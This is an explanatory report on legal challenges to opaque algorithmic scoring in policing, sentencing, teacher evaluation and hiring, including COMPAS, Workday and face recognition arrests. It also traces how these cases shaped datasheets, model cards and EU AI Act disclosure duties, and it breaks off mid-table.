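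In seven of the Post's eight cases, the person arrested was Black. This is consistent with laboratory tests, which have found that many products return false matches more often for Black faces. But eight cases are too few to separate this cause from others, such as who is in the mugshot databases and whom police search for. Several people on the ACLU's longer list, including Kimberlee Williams, are white.

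The wording of the lead-only rule is also a problem. Jacksonville Beach's policy called matches "strictly investigative leads" and told officers to rely on the agency's own identification, but it didn't explain what that required, so an officer could reasonably think a line-up was enough. Ordinary checks could have prevented nearly all of these arrests, so the industry is right that officers failed. But the same failure in so many departments suggests that a general warning is not enough, and that a rule needs to specify which evidence counts, as Detroit's now does.

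### Osorio v. Kilmer

A department's policy is internal, and an officer who ignores it may face no consequences. In *Osorio v. Kilmer*, a federal judge in Kentucky considered whether the Constitution imposes a similar limit. Prosecutors had charged Osorio with trying to cash a fraudulent cheque in Florence, where the Post had found four unsupported arrests. They dropped the case in 2025 after he showed he had not been at the bank. He then sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

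Kilmer had searched with a picture from the bank's security camera. According to *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now newsletter, 2026), the software returned an old booking photo of Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and a different man's Facebook profile. At least one of the two results had to be wrong, and the lawsuit contains no explanation of why Kilmer chose Osorio. Florence police also had a rule to treat matches only as leads.

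Judge S. Chad Meredith ruled in November 2026 that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Meredith found good reason to believe that no judge would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he reached his conclusion. He also refused, at this stage, to grant Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they broke clearly established law.

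The ruling lets the suit go ahead on the facts Osorio alleges. It does not find Kilmer liable, and he denies wrongdoing. Other courts do not have to follow the ruling, and it leaves open what counts as corroboration. Kilmer is accused of having none, whereas the police in Jacksonville Beach had a line-up, so Dillon's suit could require a court to decide whether a witness picking out a lookalike counts as corroboration.

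## Lawsuits over scores that people could not inspect

*Osorio v. Kilmer* is about what a detective did with a software result, while other lawsuits are about the software itself. In each of those, the people affected could not see how it had produced a score or a match. Courts can order a company or a police force to hand over records, decide who is legally responsible for a tool, and require a fairer procedure. They rarely establish how often a score is wrong, because a judge can usually decide the case without knowing. None of the courts in these four cases has measured the software's error rate.

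| Case | What the person wanted | What they could not see | What the court did |
|---|---|---|---|
| *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin, 2016 | A new sentencing hearing without the risk score | How COMPAS weighs its inputs | Allowed the score, with written cautions |
| Houston teachers, Texas, 2017 | A fair chance to contest the scores used against them | The formula and the full comparison data | Let the claim about procedure go forward |
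| *State v. Arteaga*, New Jersey, 2023 | Technical details of a face recognition search | The software's workings and error rates | Ordered disclosure |
| *Mobley v. Workday*, California, since 2023 | Damages and an end to alleged discrimination | Which applications the software scored, and applicants' ages | Let most claims go forward, with no ruling yet on bias |

### A secret risk score at sentencing

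According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's opinion in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The report for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that rated him high-risk on all three scales, and a warning that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor urged the judge to use them anyway. The judge mentioned the scores twice, ruled out probation partly because of them, and sentenced Loomis to eleven years, six of them in custody.

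Loomis asked for a new hearing, arguing that he could not challenge the scores' accuracy because COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, treated the calculation as a trade secret. His expert witness testified that the judge did not know whether the software had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that Loomis could still check the report's 21 questions and answers, such as the number of times police had arrested him (12), and could argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong. That lets a defendant correct a wrong answer, but not challenge how much weight the software gives each answer.

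The secrecy also made it hard for the court to determine how COMPAS used sex. Loomis said it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared each person with others of the same sex, and neither side could check. The court did not settle the question, but ruled that using sex was acceptable because it made the scores more accurate.

In July 2016 the court upheld the sentence but limited the use of COMPAS. Scores may not determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and they may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can safely be supervised in the community. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score must now carry a written notice of these limits, along with five cautions:

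- The developer has kept secret how the software weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet checked its accuracy on Wisconsin's population.
- Northpointe designed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

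By requiring this notice, the court created an early duty to document a scoring system. The judges wanted the notice to change as new research appeared. Its weakness is that it contains no numbers, so a judge who reads it learns that COMPAS may be harsher on minority defendants, but not by how much.

The court cited ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, then less than two months old, and several validation studies. A New York study had found the software's accuracy satisfactory. A 2007 review for California's prison department had found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there. A 2010 study for the same department concluded that the software was reliable, although its violence scale fell short of the usual standard. The court said it was in no position to judge this research and endorsed none of it.

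Loomis did not benefit from the ruling. The trial judge later said that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that he had given the score "little or no weight". That is hard to reconcile with what the judge said at the hearing, and nobody can test his account of what he would have done without the score.

### Houston's teachers

In 2011 Houston's school district licensed EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS that compares the test results of a teacher's pupils with the statewide average for the same grade or course. Courthouse News reports that the teachers' union and six teachers sued in April 2014. According to the legal research site Midpage, there was evidence that teachers had resigned or lost their posts because of low scores. The district gave teachers summary reports and lists of the pupils linked to them,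 but not the algorithm or the full comparison data.

A teacher could use those lists to check whether the software had credited her with the right pupils, but she could not recalculate her score, because it also depended on the results of pupils she had never taught.

The teachers relied on the constitutional right to due process, which requires a government employer to give employees with protected jobs a fair chance to contest the reasons for dismissal. In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas described a conflict between this right and the "understandable secrecy" of commercial algorithms, and it let the teachers' procedural claim go forward.

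Houston's teachers did better than Loomis for at least two reasons. The Wisconsin court treated his score as one factor among several, while Houston used low scores as grounds for removing teachers. Loomis had also seen the inputs to his score, but the teachers had seen only some of theirs.

The case ended in a settlement. According to the American Federation of Teachers, the national union, this in practice stopped the district from dismissing teachers over these scores, because it had no contractor "willing or able" to meet the court's standards for opening them to inspection. The case did not decide whether the scores were accurate, including the EVAAS score that rated one plaintiff, the award-winning teacher Daniel Santos, as ineffective.

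### Details of a face recognition search

Francisco Arteaga, charged with armed robbery in New Jersey, learned that face recognition had helped identify him. His lawyer asked prosecutors for the software's name, maker and version, its source code, the facial measurements it used, and its rates of false matches and misses. Prosecutors refused, and the trial judge supported them. In June 2023 three appeals judges ruled for Arteaga, according to the New Jersey State Bar Foundation.

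American prosecutors must give the defence any evidence that favours the accused. But neither side could know whether these details would help Arteaga until his lawyers had seen them. The appeals court counted the technology's novelty as a reason to disclose them. As quoted by the forensic science blog Smith Forensic (2023), it also relied on people's role in producing the images and the fact that no New Jersey court had found the technology reliable. Judge Hany Mawla wrote that a defendant "must have the tools to impeach the State's case".

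Few defence lawyers could do much with source code, but a version number lets an expert look for an independent test of the same product, like the one that exposed the faults in the British police's Cognitec software. The error rates that prosecutors can supply will probably come from laboratory tests, so they may be lower than the software's error rates in real cases.

Defendants' right to details of face recognition searches is not yet secure. In *State v. Miles*, an informant knew a suspect as "Fat Daddy". Police ran photos from a social media account through face recognition software, which returned Miles's mugshot, and the informant confirmed that the mugshot showed the same man. An appeals court upheld Miles's right to details of the search, but prosecutors took the question to New Jersey's Supreme Court, according to Biometric Update's *Fight over disclosure of FRT used by NJ cops*.

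In his *Respondent's Supplemental Brief*, Miles asks the court to adopt the *Arteaga* rule of broad disclosure. In December 2025, while the appeal was pending, the New Jersey Public Defender filed a brief supporting disclosure, the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Public Defender* (2025). Its appendix includes published research on eyewitness identification and on the mistakes people make when they use face recognition software. Lawyers have to take error rates from outside research because a single prosecution does not produce any.

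### Whether a software vendor counts as an employer's agent

Due process binds governments, not private companies, so a person turned down by a private employer must rely mainly on discrimination law. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle there, because a plaintiff claiming disparate impact must identify a practice and show that it caused a significant gap between groups.

In February 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday, which sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and never got one. Some rejections came within hours, which the plaintiffs say suggests that no person had read the application. His résumé names Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which could have signalled his race. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate,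 Seek Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs cite a Workday witness who said that employers received more than 356 million applications through the software in 2024 and made over 27 million offers.

That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If Mobley had had that chance each time, the probability of 100 rejections in a row would be less than 1 in 2,000. But if his chance was only 1% each time, perhaps because he applied for very competitive jobs, the probability would be more than a third. The rejections justify asking questions, but they cannot show discrimination, or whether software or recruiters were responsible.

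Federal discrimination law covers employers, employment agencies and their agents. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday was not an employment agency, because nothing suggested that it recruited candidates, but that it could be an agent. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that its status as an agent depended on how far employers had plausibly handed over the job of rejecting and advancing applicants. Lin compared Workday's tools with a spreadsheet, whose maker is not liable if an employer uses it to sort applicants by age and ignores the older ones. Mobley alleged that Workday's software did more than apply the employer's rules, because it recommended some people and rejected others.

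Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional bias but let his disparate impact claims continue. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws, had supported Mobley. But in April 2025 President Trump ordered it and the Justice Department to stop using the disparate impact theory (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). Private lawsuits like this one therefore matter more than they did when Mobley filed.

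### More than 15,000 applicants

In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join his age discrimination claim. Workday had argued that nobody could belong to such a group, because it does not recommend applicants, screen them out or predict how well they will do. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) contrasts that argument with Workday's website, which advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations". One Workday tool, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

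Lin set three conditions for membership. Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the person's application, and the result must not have been a recommendation to hire. The employer must also have received that result, or Workday must have rejected the person automatically. She left the two sides to work out whether a "good" match counts as a recommendation.

Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period and that hundreds of millions of people might join the case. Lin answered that alleged discrimination on a large scale was no reason to keep people from hearing about it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that courts approve this first step almost routinely. KEYT reported that Workday called the order preliminary and said it "relies on allegations, not evidence". Workday was correct, since the stricter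 test comes after the two sides exchange evidence.

In 2026 Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere had agreed with that reading, but Lin rejected it in March, HR Dive (2026) reports. She dismissed some claims under California law. She also dismissed the disability claim of a cancer survivor with asthma, who had not described how the software discriminated against people with physical disabilities. Applicants who have never seen how a tool works will often struggle to explain how it does harm. The plaintiffs tried again, alleging that Workday's tools could infer illness from patterns such as gaps in employment.

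In June, Lin refused to dismiss most of the revised claims, including that one. She also accepted that people outside California could sue under the state's law, because they alleged that Workday had developed and run the tools at its California headquarters. Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the proper procedure to add it. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, Workday had argued that it could not be liable under California law if its customer would not be. Lin ruled that an agent can be liable for its own discrimination.

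In September the plaintiffs asked to sue on behalf of nationwide classes of applicants, alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined by then. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that two companies built the three disputed tools and trained them on different data. It also argues that each customer decides whether to switch the tools on, and that the customer's recruiters decide whom to reject. Workday says that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI scored them.

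Workday also says that the plaintiffs' statements describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the tools and nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the tools do no harm. People join a case like this because employers turned them down, so rejections will dominate their accounts of both groups of employers. A useful comparison would need the rejection rates of older and younger applicants in each group.

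The figures support Workday's narrower point that a rejection alone does not show that the AI scored an application, since only about 18% of those employers had switched on a disputed tool. But if employers with the tools were spread evenly, there would be more than an 85% chance that a person who applied to ten employers had applied to at least one with a tool switched on. Many of the 15,000 may therefore have been scored without being able to prove it.

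### Scores on file, ages missing

Some of the missing evidence probably exists. Workday told the court in 2025 that it could see which customers had switched on AI features and, if a customer consented, could look up the match rating an applicant had received. Its contracts bar it from accessing applicants' confidential data except under a court order. So the dispute over who was scored is partly about access to records, which a judge can order.

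Disparities by age are harder to assess. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the two sides exchanged contained no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused any disparity. A court cannot order a company to hand over records that nobody kept. Without ages, neither side can calculate an impact ratio for older applicants to support its case.

Lin had suggested using graduation year to identify older applicants who should be notified of the case, but it would be an imprecise way to measure bias. Suppose a tool rates 30% of older applicants and 40% of younger ones as strong matches, an impact ratio of 0.75. If the two groups are the same size and graduation year misclassifies a fifth of each, the measured rates become 32% and 38%. The ratio rises to 0.84, above the usual warning threshold of 0.8. Some of the plaintiffs had also omitted clues to their age from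 their applications, as older job seekers often do.

Workday says that its technology looks only at qualifications, that it does not train its tools to use or identify protected characteristics such as age, and that it tests its products rigorously to confirm they do not harm protected groups. Leaving age out protects applicants' privacy and makes deliberate bias less likely. But software can disadvantage older people without using anyone's age, for example by favouring recent qualifications, and checking for that requires some record of age. Workday's public statements do not explain what data it used in its tests.

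On 9 March 2027 Lin will hear the plaintiffs' September request to sue as nationwide classes and Workday's November motion to break up the age group. If she grants Workday's motion, the group's members would have to sue separately, and few could afford a statistical study of Workday's software over one lost job. If she denies it, the plaintiffs will still have to prove the disparity with the data they have.

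### Reports that applicants never saw

Few people have sued over hiring software, and one likely reason, according to Insurance Journal, is that many applicants do not know when employers use it. In a second California case, the plaintiffs allege that Eightfold AI used AI to build reports on job applicants without their knowledge or consent, taking personal information from unverified outside sources and ranking candidates by their "likelihood of success". In March 2026, HR Dive described the case as ongoing.

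The allegation concerns what Eightfold collected and whether it told anyone. If the court finds this sufficient, the plaintiffs would not need to show that the rankings were biased or inaccurate, and they could avoid the search for missing data that has slowed Mobley's case. If they won, applicants would learn that a report on them existed, but not whether it was accurate.

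## How these cases entered the proposals for datasheets and model cards

Loomis, the Houston teachers and Mobley all went to court over scores they could not check. In 2018 two overlapping groups of researchers proposed that developers write down what they know about a system and publish it with the product, before anyone has to sue. "Datasheets for Datasets" proposed this for data, and "Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposed it for trained systems. Both papers gave policing and hiring as reasons, and the model cards paper added education, but they had much better evidence of harm in policing than in the other two.

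### What the two papers cited

The earlier proposal was *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues. In the first draft, posted on 23 March 2018, they named police face searches, criminal risk scores and programs that filter job applications. In the version for a Stockholm workshop that year, they supported the point about criminal justice with *The Perpetual Line-Up*, a 2016 Georgetown Law report on unregulated police face recognition, along with a supplier's web page on facial recognition and a 2006 article on risk assessment. For hiring, they cited "Hiring Algorithms Are Not Neutral", an article co-written by Cathy O'Neil. They did not name any school system.

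Gebru and colleagues took their examples of measured bias from outside policing, hiring and education. They cited *Gender Shades*, which Timnit Gebru had co-written, and a study of word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meanings. When the embeddings were used to complete "man is to computer programmer as woman is to", the result was "homemaker". Gebru and colleagues warned that such biases could lead to discrimination in hiring, which was a reasonable prediction rather than a documented case.

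Gebru also worked on *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), by Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google. In the first version, dated 5 October 2018, they wrote that machine learning was increasingly making a difference to people's lives in law enforcement, medicine, education and employment. Their references for three of those fields were:

| Field | References |
|---|---|
| Law enforcement | ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS; *The Perpetual Line-Up*; a 2012 study of face recognition accuracy by demographic group; a 2016 Federal Trade Commission report on big data |
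| Employment | The websites of three recruitment software vendors (Ideal, Avrio AI and Entelo) |
| Education | Product pages for Gooru's Navigator for Teachers and Turnitin's Revision Assistant |

A vendor's website can show that a product is on sale but not that it has harmed anyone, so Mitchell and colleagues were mostly anticipating harm in hiring and education. They did include "employment evaluations" in a list of government systems, citing a report on lawsuits, and probably meant cases like that of the Houston teachers.

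Even the policing evidence was limited to measured error rates and reports of unregulated use, because no wrongful arrest after a face recognition search had yet become public. Mitchell and colleagues also supported their statement that researchers had found systematic bias in criminal justice software with an odd reference, Northpointe's reply to ProPublica, in which the company argued that COMPAS was fair.

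Reuters published its story about Amazon's abandoned hiring tool a few days after the first version of the model cards paper appeared. Mitchell and colleagues did not add the story to the January 2019 conference version, but Gebru and colleagues cited it in a later version of the datasheets paper, next to *Gender Shades*, as an example of a model reproducing bias in its training data.

Other researchers were working on similar ideas at the time:

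- Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for collections of language data, which might record, for example, the native language of the people who labelled the text.
- Sarah Holland and colleagues proposed the Dataset Nutrition Label, a standard summary of a dataset's main features.
- Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018), in *FactSheets*, proposed that suppliers of AI services, such as their employer IBM, publish a declaration covering a whole service, which may combine many models.
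- Selbst (2017), in *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing*, proposed that police forces study the likely effects of a predictive system and let the public comment.
- Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, a report for the AI Now Institute, extended a similar idea to all public agencies, with a review before purchase, public disclosure, a comment period and a chance to challenge the agency's account.

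Datasheets, model cards and FactSheets put the work on the developer, while impact assessments put it on the deployer. This is the order in which the cases and the proposals became public:

| Date | Case or evidence | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS | |
| July 2016 | The *Loomis* ruling | |
| 2017 | The Houston teachers' ruling | Impact statements for police software |
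| Early 2018 | *Gender Shades* | |
| March 2018 | | Datasheets, first draft |
| April 2018 | | Impact assessments for public agencies |
| August 2018 | | FactSheets |
| October 2018 | Amazon's hiring tool | Model cards, first version |
| June 2020 | The arrest of Robert Williams | |
| August 2020 | England's A-level grades | |

The Williams arrest and the A-level grades are now standard examples of why documentation matters, but both happened too late to have prompted these proposals. The arrest was the kind of harm the researchers had feared, since Detroit police relied on a type of software already known to make more errors on some groups. The A-level case is a weaker example, because Ofqual documented its formula thoroughly, though only on the day the grades came out.

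### Why developers should supply the evidence

Mitchell and colleagues started from the observation that faults in commercial systems were "only exposed after models were put into use", when the people affected reported what had happened to them. Joy Buolamwini, for example, began testing commercial products after face recognition systems failed to detect her own face. ProPublica had to assemble its own file of COMPAS scores and court records. In both cases outsiders did work that the developer could have done before selling the product.

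Gebru and colleagues made a related argument about data. A model can do well on a standard test but badly in use, because the people it is used on differ from the people in its training data. Many developers, often with little knowledge of the subject, also train models on datasets that somebody else assembled. A fault in a dataset may carry over to every model trained on it, and the developers of those models may struggle to trace the cause. The people who assembled the dataset know the most about it, so they should record what they know once, for everyone who uses it later.

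Some evidence of errors was available years before the best-known cases, so it is a little too strong to say that errors came to light only after release. Mitchell and colleagues cited a 2012 study of face recognition accuracy by demographic group. But that study was in an engineering journal, where few police officers would look, which strengthens the case for putting error rates in a document that comes with the software.

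Gebru and colleagues took the name "datasheet" from electronics. Even a cheap capacitor has a datasheet that gives its operating temperatures, tolerance and dimensions, with graphs of its behaviour. An engineer can use it to decide whether the part suits a circuit that its manufacturer has never seen. Gebru and colleagues wanted developers to be able to choose datasets the same way.

The analogy with electronics datasheets is weaker on enforcement. Engineers can measure a capacitor themselves, and its manufacturer tests it to International Electrotechnical Commission standards, which almost 20,000 experts help to write. A false datasheet is therefore likely to be discovered. In 2018 machine learning had no such standards, and an employer who doubted a vendor's figures could not check them cheaply.

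Cars and drugs offer better parallels for testing by group. Manufacturers modelled almost all crash-test dummies on the male body, although women suffered more serious injuries than men in similar accidents. According to Gebru and colleagues, American safety standards did not require "female" dummies in frontal crash tests until 2011. Drug companies had tested many drugs mainly on men. Of ten drugs withdrawn in the United States between 1997 and 2001, eight had worse side effects for women. A 1998 rule required companies to break down safety and efficacy results by sex, race and age. Mitchell and colleagues used the same two histories to argue that an average can hide a serious danger to one group.

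Regulators required the change in both industries, but it was still slow. In 2013, most federally funded trials still did not break down their results by sex. Gebru and colleagues expected machine learning to need laws too, especially for high-stakes uses, and did not think voluntary datasheets would be enough.

### What a datasheet asks

The final version of "Datasheets for Datasets" groups its questions under seven headings: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. Most of the questions need descriptive answers because, when product teams at two American technology companies tried earlier versions, the researchers found that yes-or-no questions produced poor answers.

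ProPublica's file of Florida defendants shows what the questions are for. These are some of them, with the answers that ProPublica could have given:

| Heading | Question, in short | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | What label does each record carry? | Whether police arrested the person again within two years, which is not the same as whether the person committed a crime |
| Collection process | What period does the data cover? | Scores from 2013 and 2014, and arrests up to about 1 April 2016 |
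| Preprocessing | Which records did you remove? | People without a full two years of follow-up, but only if they had no new arrest |
| Uses | What should nobody use it for? | Estimating how much crime each group commits |
| Maintenance | How will users learn of corrections? | Unknown |

Anyone who read the second and third answers together could have noticed the error that Barenstein pointed out three years later. A datasheet would not have guaranteed an earlier discovery, since ProPublica might have described its mistake without noticing it, but it would have put the relevant facts in one place.

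Gebru and colleagues intended the datasheet questions partly to make people think about the data they collect, so they did not want software to fill in the answers. They advised reading most of the questions before collection starts. Amazon's engineers, for instance, would have had to write down that most of their ten years of résumés came from men.

Early drafts of the datasheet questions had a separate heading for legal and ethical considerations. Product teams tended to avoid those questions when they were grouped together, so the researchers spread them among the other headings. After consulting lawyers, they also replaced questions about regulatory compliance with factual questions that did not require a legal judgement. Someone collecting data about people now has to say whether and how those people consented, but not whether the collection was lawful. This probably produces more answers,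 but readers have to draw the legal conclusion themselves.

### A model card for an invented résumé ranker

Mitchell and colleagues proposed a model card of one or two pages with nine headings. Under "factors" and "quantitative analyses" they asked for disaggregated evaluation, including results for combinations of groups. To show why combinations matter, they cited a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of not hiring Black women. The court reasoned that the company could not have discriminated against Black women because it hired many women and many Black people. But the women it hired were white secretaries, and the Black people were men in factory jobs.

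The following card is for an imaginary product called Sorter 2.1. All the details and figures are invented.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model details | Version 2.1, March 2026. Compares a résumé with a job posting and gives a score from 0 to 100. The card gives an address for questions and complaints. |
| Intended use | Helping recruiters decide which applications to read first for customer service jobs in the United States. |
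| Uses ruled out | Rejecting anyone automatically; ranking people for other kinds of job; scoring résumés in languages other than English; setting pay. |
| Factors | Sex and age, as applicants stated them. We have not tested for differences by race or disability. |
| Metrics | Selection rate, impact ratio, false negative rate and false positive rate, at a threshold of 70. We chose 70 because it recommends about a third of applicants. |
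| Evaluation data | 4,000 applications from 2025, with 1,000 from each group below. Two recruiters judged whether each applicant was qualified, without seeing names or ages. |
| Training data | 600,000 résumés sent to 12 employers, 64% of them from men. The model learned to predict whom the employers interviewed. |
| Quantitative analyses | See the next table. |
| Ethical considerations | The employers' past choices may have been biased, and the model may repeat that bias. |
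| Caveats and recommendations | At this threshold the model misses nearly half of qualified women aged 40 or over. Read a random sample of low-scoring applications, and test the model on your own applicants. |

In the test, 300 of the 1,000 people in each group were qualified:

| Group | Recommended | Impact ratio | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men under 40 | 34.5% | 1.00 | 20% | 15% |
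| Women under 40 | 32.9% | 0.95 | 23% | 14% |
| Men aged 40 or over | 31.6% | 0.92 | 25% | 13% |
| Women aged 40 or over | 23.5% | 0.68 | 45% | 10% |

An employer who looked only at sex would find an impact ratio of 0.85 for women, and one who looked only at age would find 0.82 for people aged 40 or over. Both ratios pass the four-fifths rule, but the ratio for women aged 40 or over is 0.68, which fails. If 200 qualified women aged 40 or over applied, about 90 would score below the threshold, compared with about 40 of 200 qualified men under 40.

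Mitchell and colleagues also wanted cards to include confidence intervals, because results for small groups are less certain. With 300 qualified people in each group, the 95% interval for the false negative rate is about 39% to 51% for older women and 15% to 25% for younger men. These intervals are far apart, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. With only 20 qualified people in each group, the intervals would have overlapped and the company could have reported no significant difference.

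Mitchell and colleagues suggested that an online card should ideally have a slider for the threshold. An employer who can interview only the top 10% of applicants would need it, because the figures above apply only at a threshold of 70.

A card like this would have helped in several of the earlier cases. It could have given figures for the racial differences that Wisconsin's notice about COMPAS only mentioned, and given British police the Cognitec software's false match rates for Black women. Loomis would still not have learned from a card how COMPAS weighs each answer. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that developers need not reveal private information or proprietary training techniques, so a card gives a system's error rates but may not show why the errors occur.

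### The limits that the researchers admitted

The invented company was honest, but a dishonest one could have written a flattering model card using only true figures. In every group, 70% or 71% of the people Sorter recommends are qualified. A vendor could publish only that number, the positive predictive value, and call the product equally accurate for everyone. Few employers would know to ask for the missing false negative rates. Northpointe relied on the same measure to defend COMPAS, but Sorter's maker could not attribute unequal error rates to different base rates, since 30% of every group is qualified.

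Mitchell and colleagues admitted that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of the people who create it, and that standard formats were unlikely to prevent misleading cards in the near term, whether deliberate or accidental. They therefore called the model card one transparency tool among many, along with outside audits, deliberate attempts to make a system fail, and better ways for users to report problems. They also intended a card to follow a careful review that found the model's benefits outweighed its risks, so publishing a card does not make a dangerous product acceptable.

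The two sample cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* show some practical limits. One describes a program that detects smiles in photos of celebrities. The card reports errors by age and sex but not by skin type, because the photos had no skin type labels, although *Gender Shades* had already shown how much skin type could matter. The other describes software that scores the toxicity of online comments, and lists the training data as proprietary. Neither program makes decisions about arrests, jobs or grades, so the paper did not test whether a police supplier or a recruitment company would publish its worst numbers.

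The toxicity card shows how useful it can be to compare versions of a model. The first version performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better. An organisation still running the first version could learn from such a card that it should upgrade, and British police forces could have learned about newer versions of Cognitec's software in the same way.

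Gebru and colleagues wrote that datasheets have limits, because the makers of a dataset cannot foresee every use of it and often lack the information about people's sex or race needed to look for bias. Workday's dispute over applicants' ages is an example from hiring. Writing a datasheet also takes time and may expose a company to lawsuits or reveal trade secrets. The researchers hoped that small companies would publish datasheets to look more open than large ones, and that bad press would push the rest to follow. Those incentives are weak for a vendor whose customers do not ask for documentation.

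Arnold and colleagues at IBM were more optimistic about standards. They agreed that suppliers, who might choose flattering measures and test conditions, should not choose their own. But they thought that if the industry defined each measure precisely, customers could repeat the tests, and suppliers could avoid burdensome compulsory testing by outsiders. They warned that demanding outside checks too early could hold back a young industry, and proposed that FactSheets be voluntary at first.

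This might work for a large bank with its own data scientists, but it is much less realistic for a school or a small police department, which has neither the staff nor the test data. Most deployers could not run a test like the National Physical Laboratory's, so they must either trust the developer's figures or rely on an independent check.

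## What laws require makers and users to disclose

Several governments have passed the kind of law that Gebru and colleagues expected. The most ambitious is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and classifies many more as "high-risk." The act requires developers of high-risk systems to supply much of what a model card would contain. As of December 2026 the bans apply, but most of the duties on high-risk systems do not start until December 2027.

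### Banned and high-risk uses in the EU

The bans took effect on 2 February 2025. Police may not use AI to predict that someone will commit a crime if the prediction relies solely on profiling or personality traits. The Act's text in *Article 5*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide, makes an exception for software that supports a human assessment already based on verifiable facts about a crime. Nobody may build a face recognition database by indiscriminately collecting photos from the internet or security cameras. Clearview AI, the product behind Angela Lipps's arrest, got its photos this way. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission also lists a ban on police using live face recognition in public places, with narrow exceptions.

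The high-risk list is much longer. These are the main entries for the three sectors in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, on a website that reproduces the Act:

| Sector | High-risk uses |
|---|---|
| Policing | Face recognition searches; rating a person's risk of offending, reoffending or becoming a victim; profiling people during an investigation; judging how reliable evidence is |
| Employment | Targeting job adverts; filtering applications; evaluating candidates; deciding on promotion or dismissal; monitoring performance |
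| Education | Deciding admissions; evaluating what students have learned; deciding what level of education someone can get; watching for cheating during tests |

Some systems that caused trouble elsewhere would fall outside this list. It has no entry for software that rates places, so PredPol's maps would probably face neither a ban nor a documentation duty. It mentions cheating "during tests", so it is unclear whether a detector that a university runs on coursework counts. The Act applies only to AI systems, and its preamble excludes software that simply carries out rules written by people, so it would probably not have covered Ofqual's formula.

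Whether the EU bans a use or classes it as high-risk can depend on how the developer describes the product. A list like Chicago's would be high-risk if described as a way to protect likely victims, but much closer to the banned kind of prediction if described as a way to find suspects.

### Who gets which document

The Act spreads its duties between the developer, which it calls the provider, and the deployer:

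| Duty | Who must do it | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Developer | National authorities, and outside assessors where the Act requires them |
| Instructions for use | Developer | Deployers, and the public through an online register |
| Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Deployer | Authorities, if they ask |
| Registration | Developer, and deployers that are public authorities | The public |
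| Assessment of the effect on fundamental rights | Public bodies and private firms that provide public services | The regulator, with a summary in the public register |
| Notice that a high-risk system is in use | Deployer | The people it assesses, and workers' representatives if it is used at work |
| Explanation of a decision | Deployer | A person whom the decision seriously affects |

A private company that uses software to rank job applicants has to tell them it does so, but it does not have to assess the software's effect on their rights or register its use. The register would list a résumé ranker without showing which private employers have bought it.

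According to *Deployer obligations*, a guide from the Austrian regulator RTR, the explanation covers the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. Someone in Loomis's position would learn more than he did in Wisconsin, but probably still not the weight given to each answer.

The instructions for use are the closest thing in the Act to a model card. The European Commission's *Article 13*, part of its online edition of the Act, lists what they must contain:

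| Model card heading | Matching duty in the Act | Difference |
|---|---|---|
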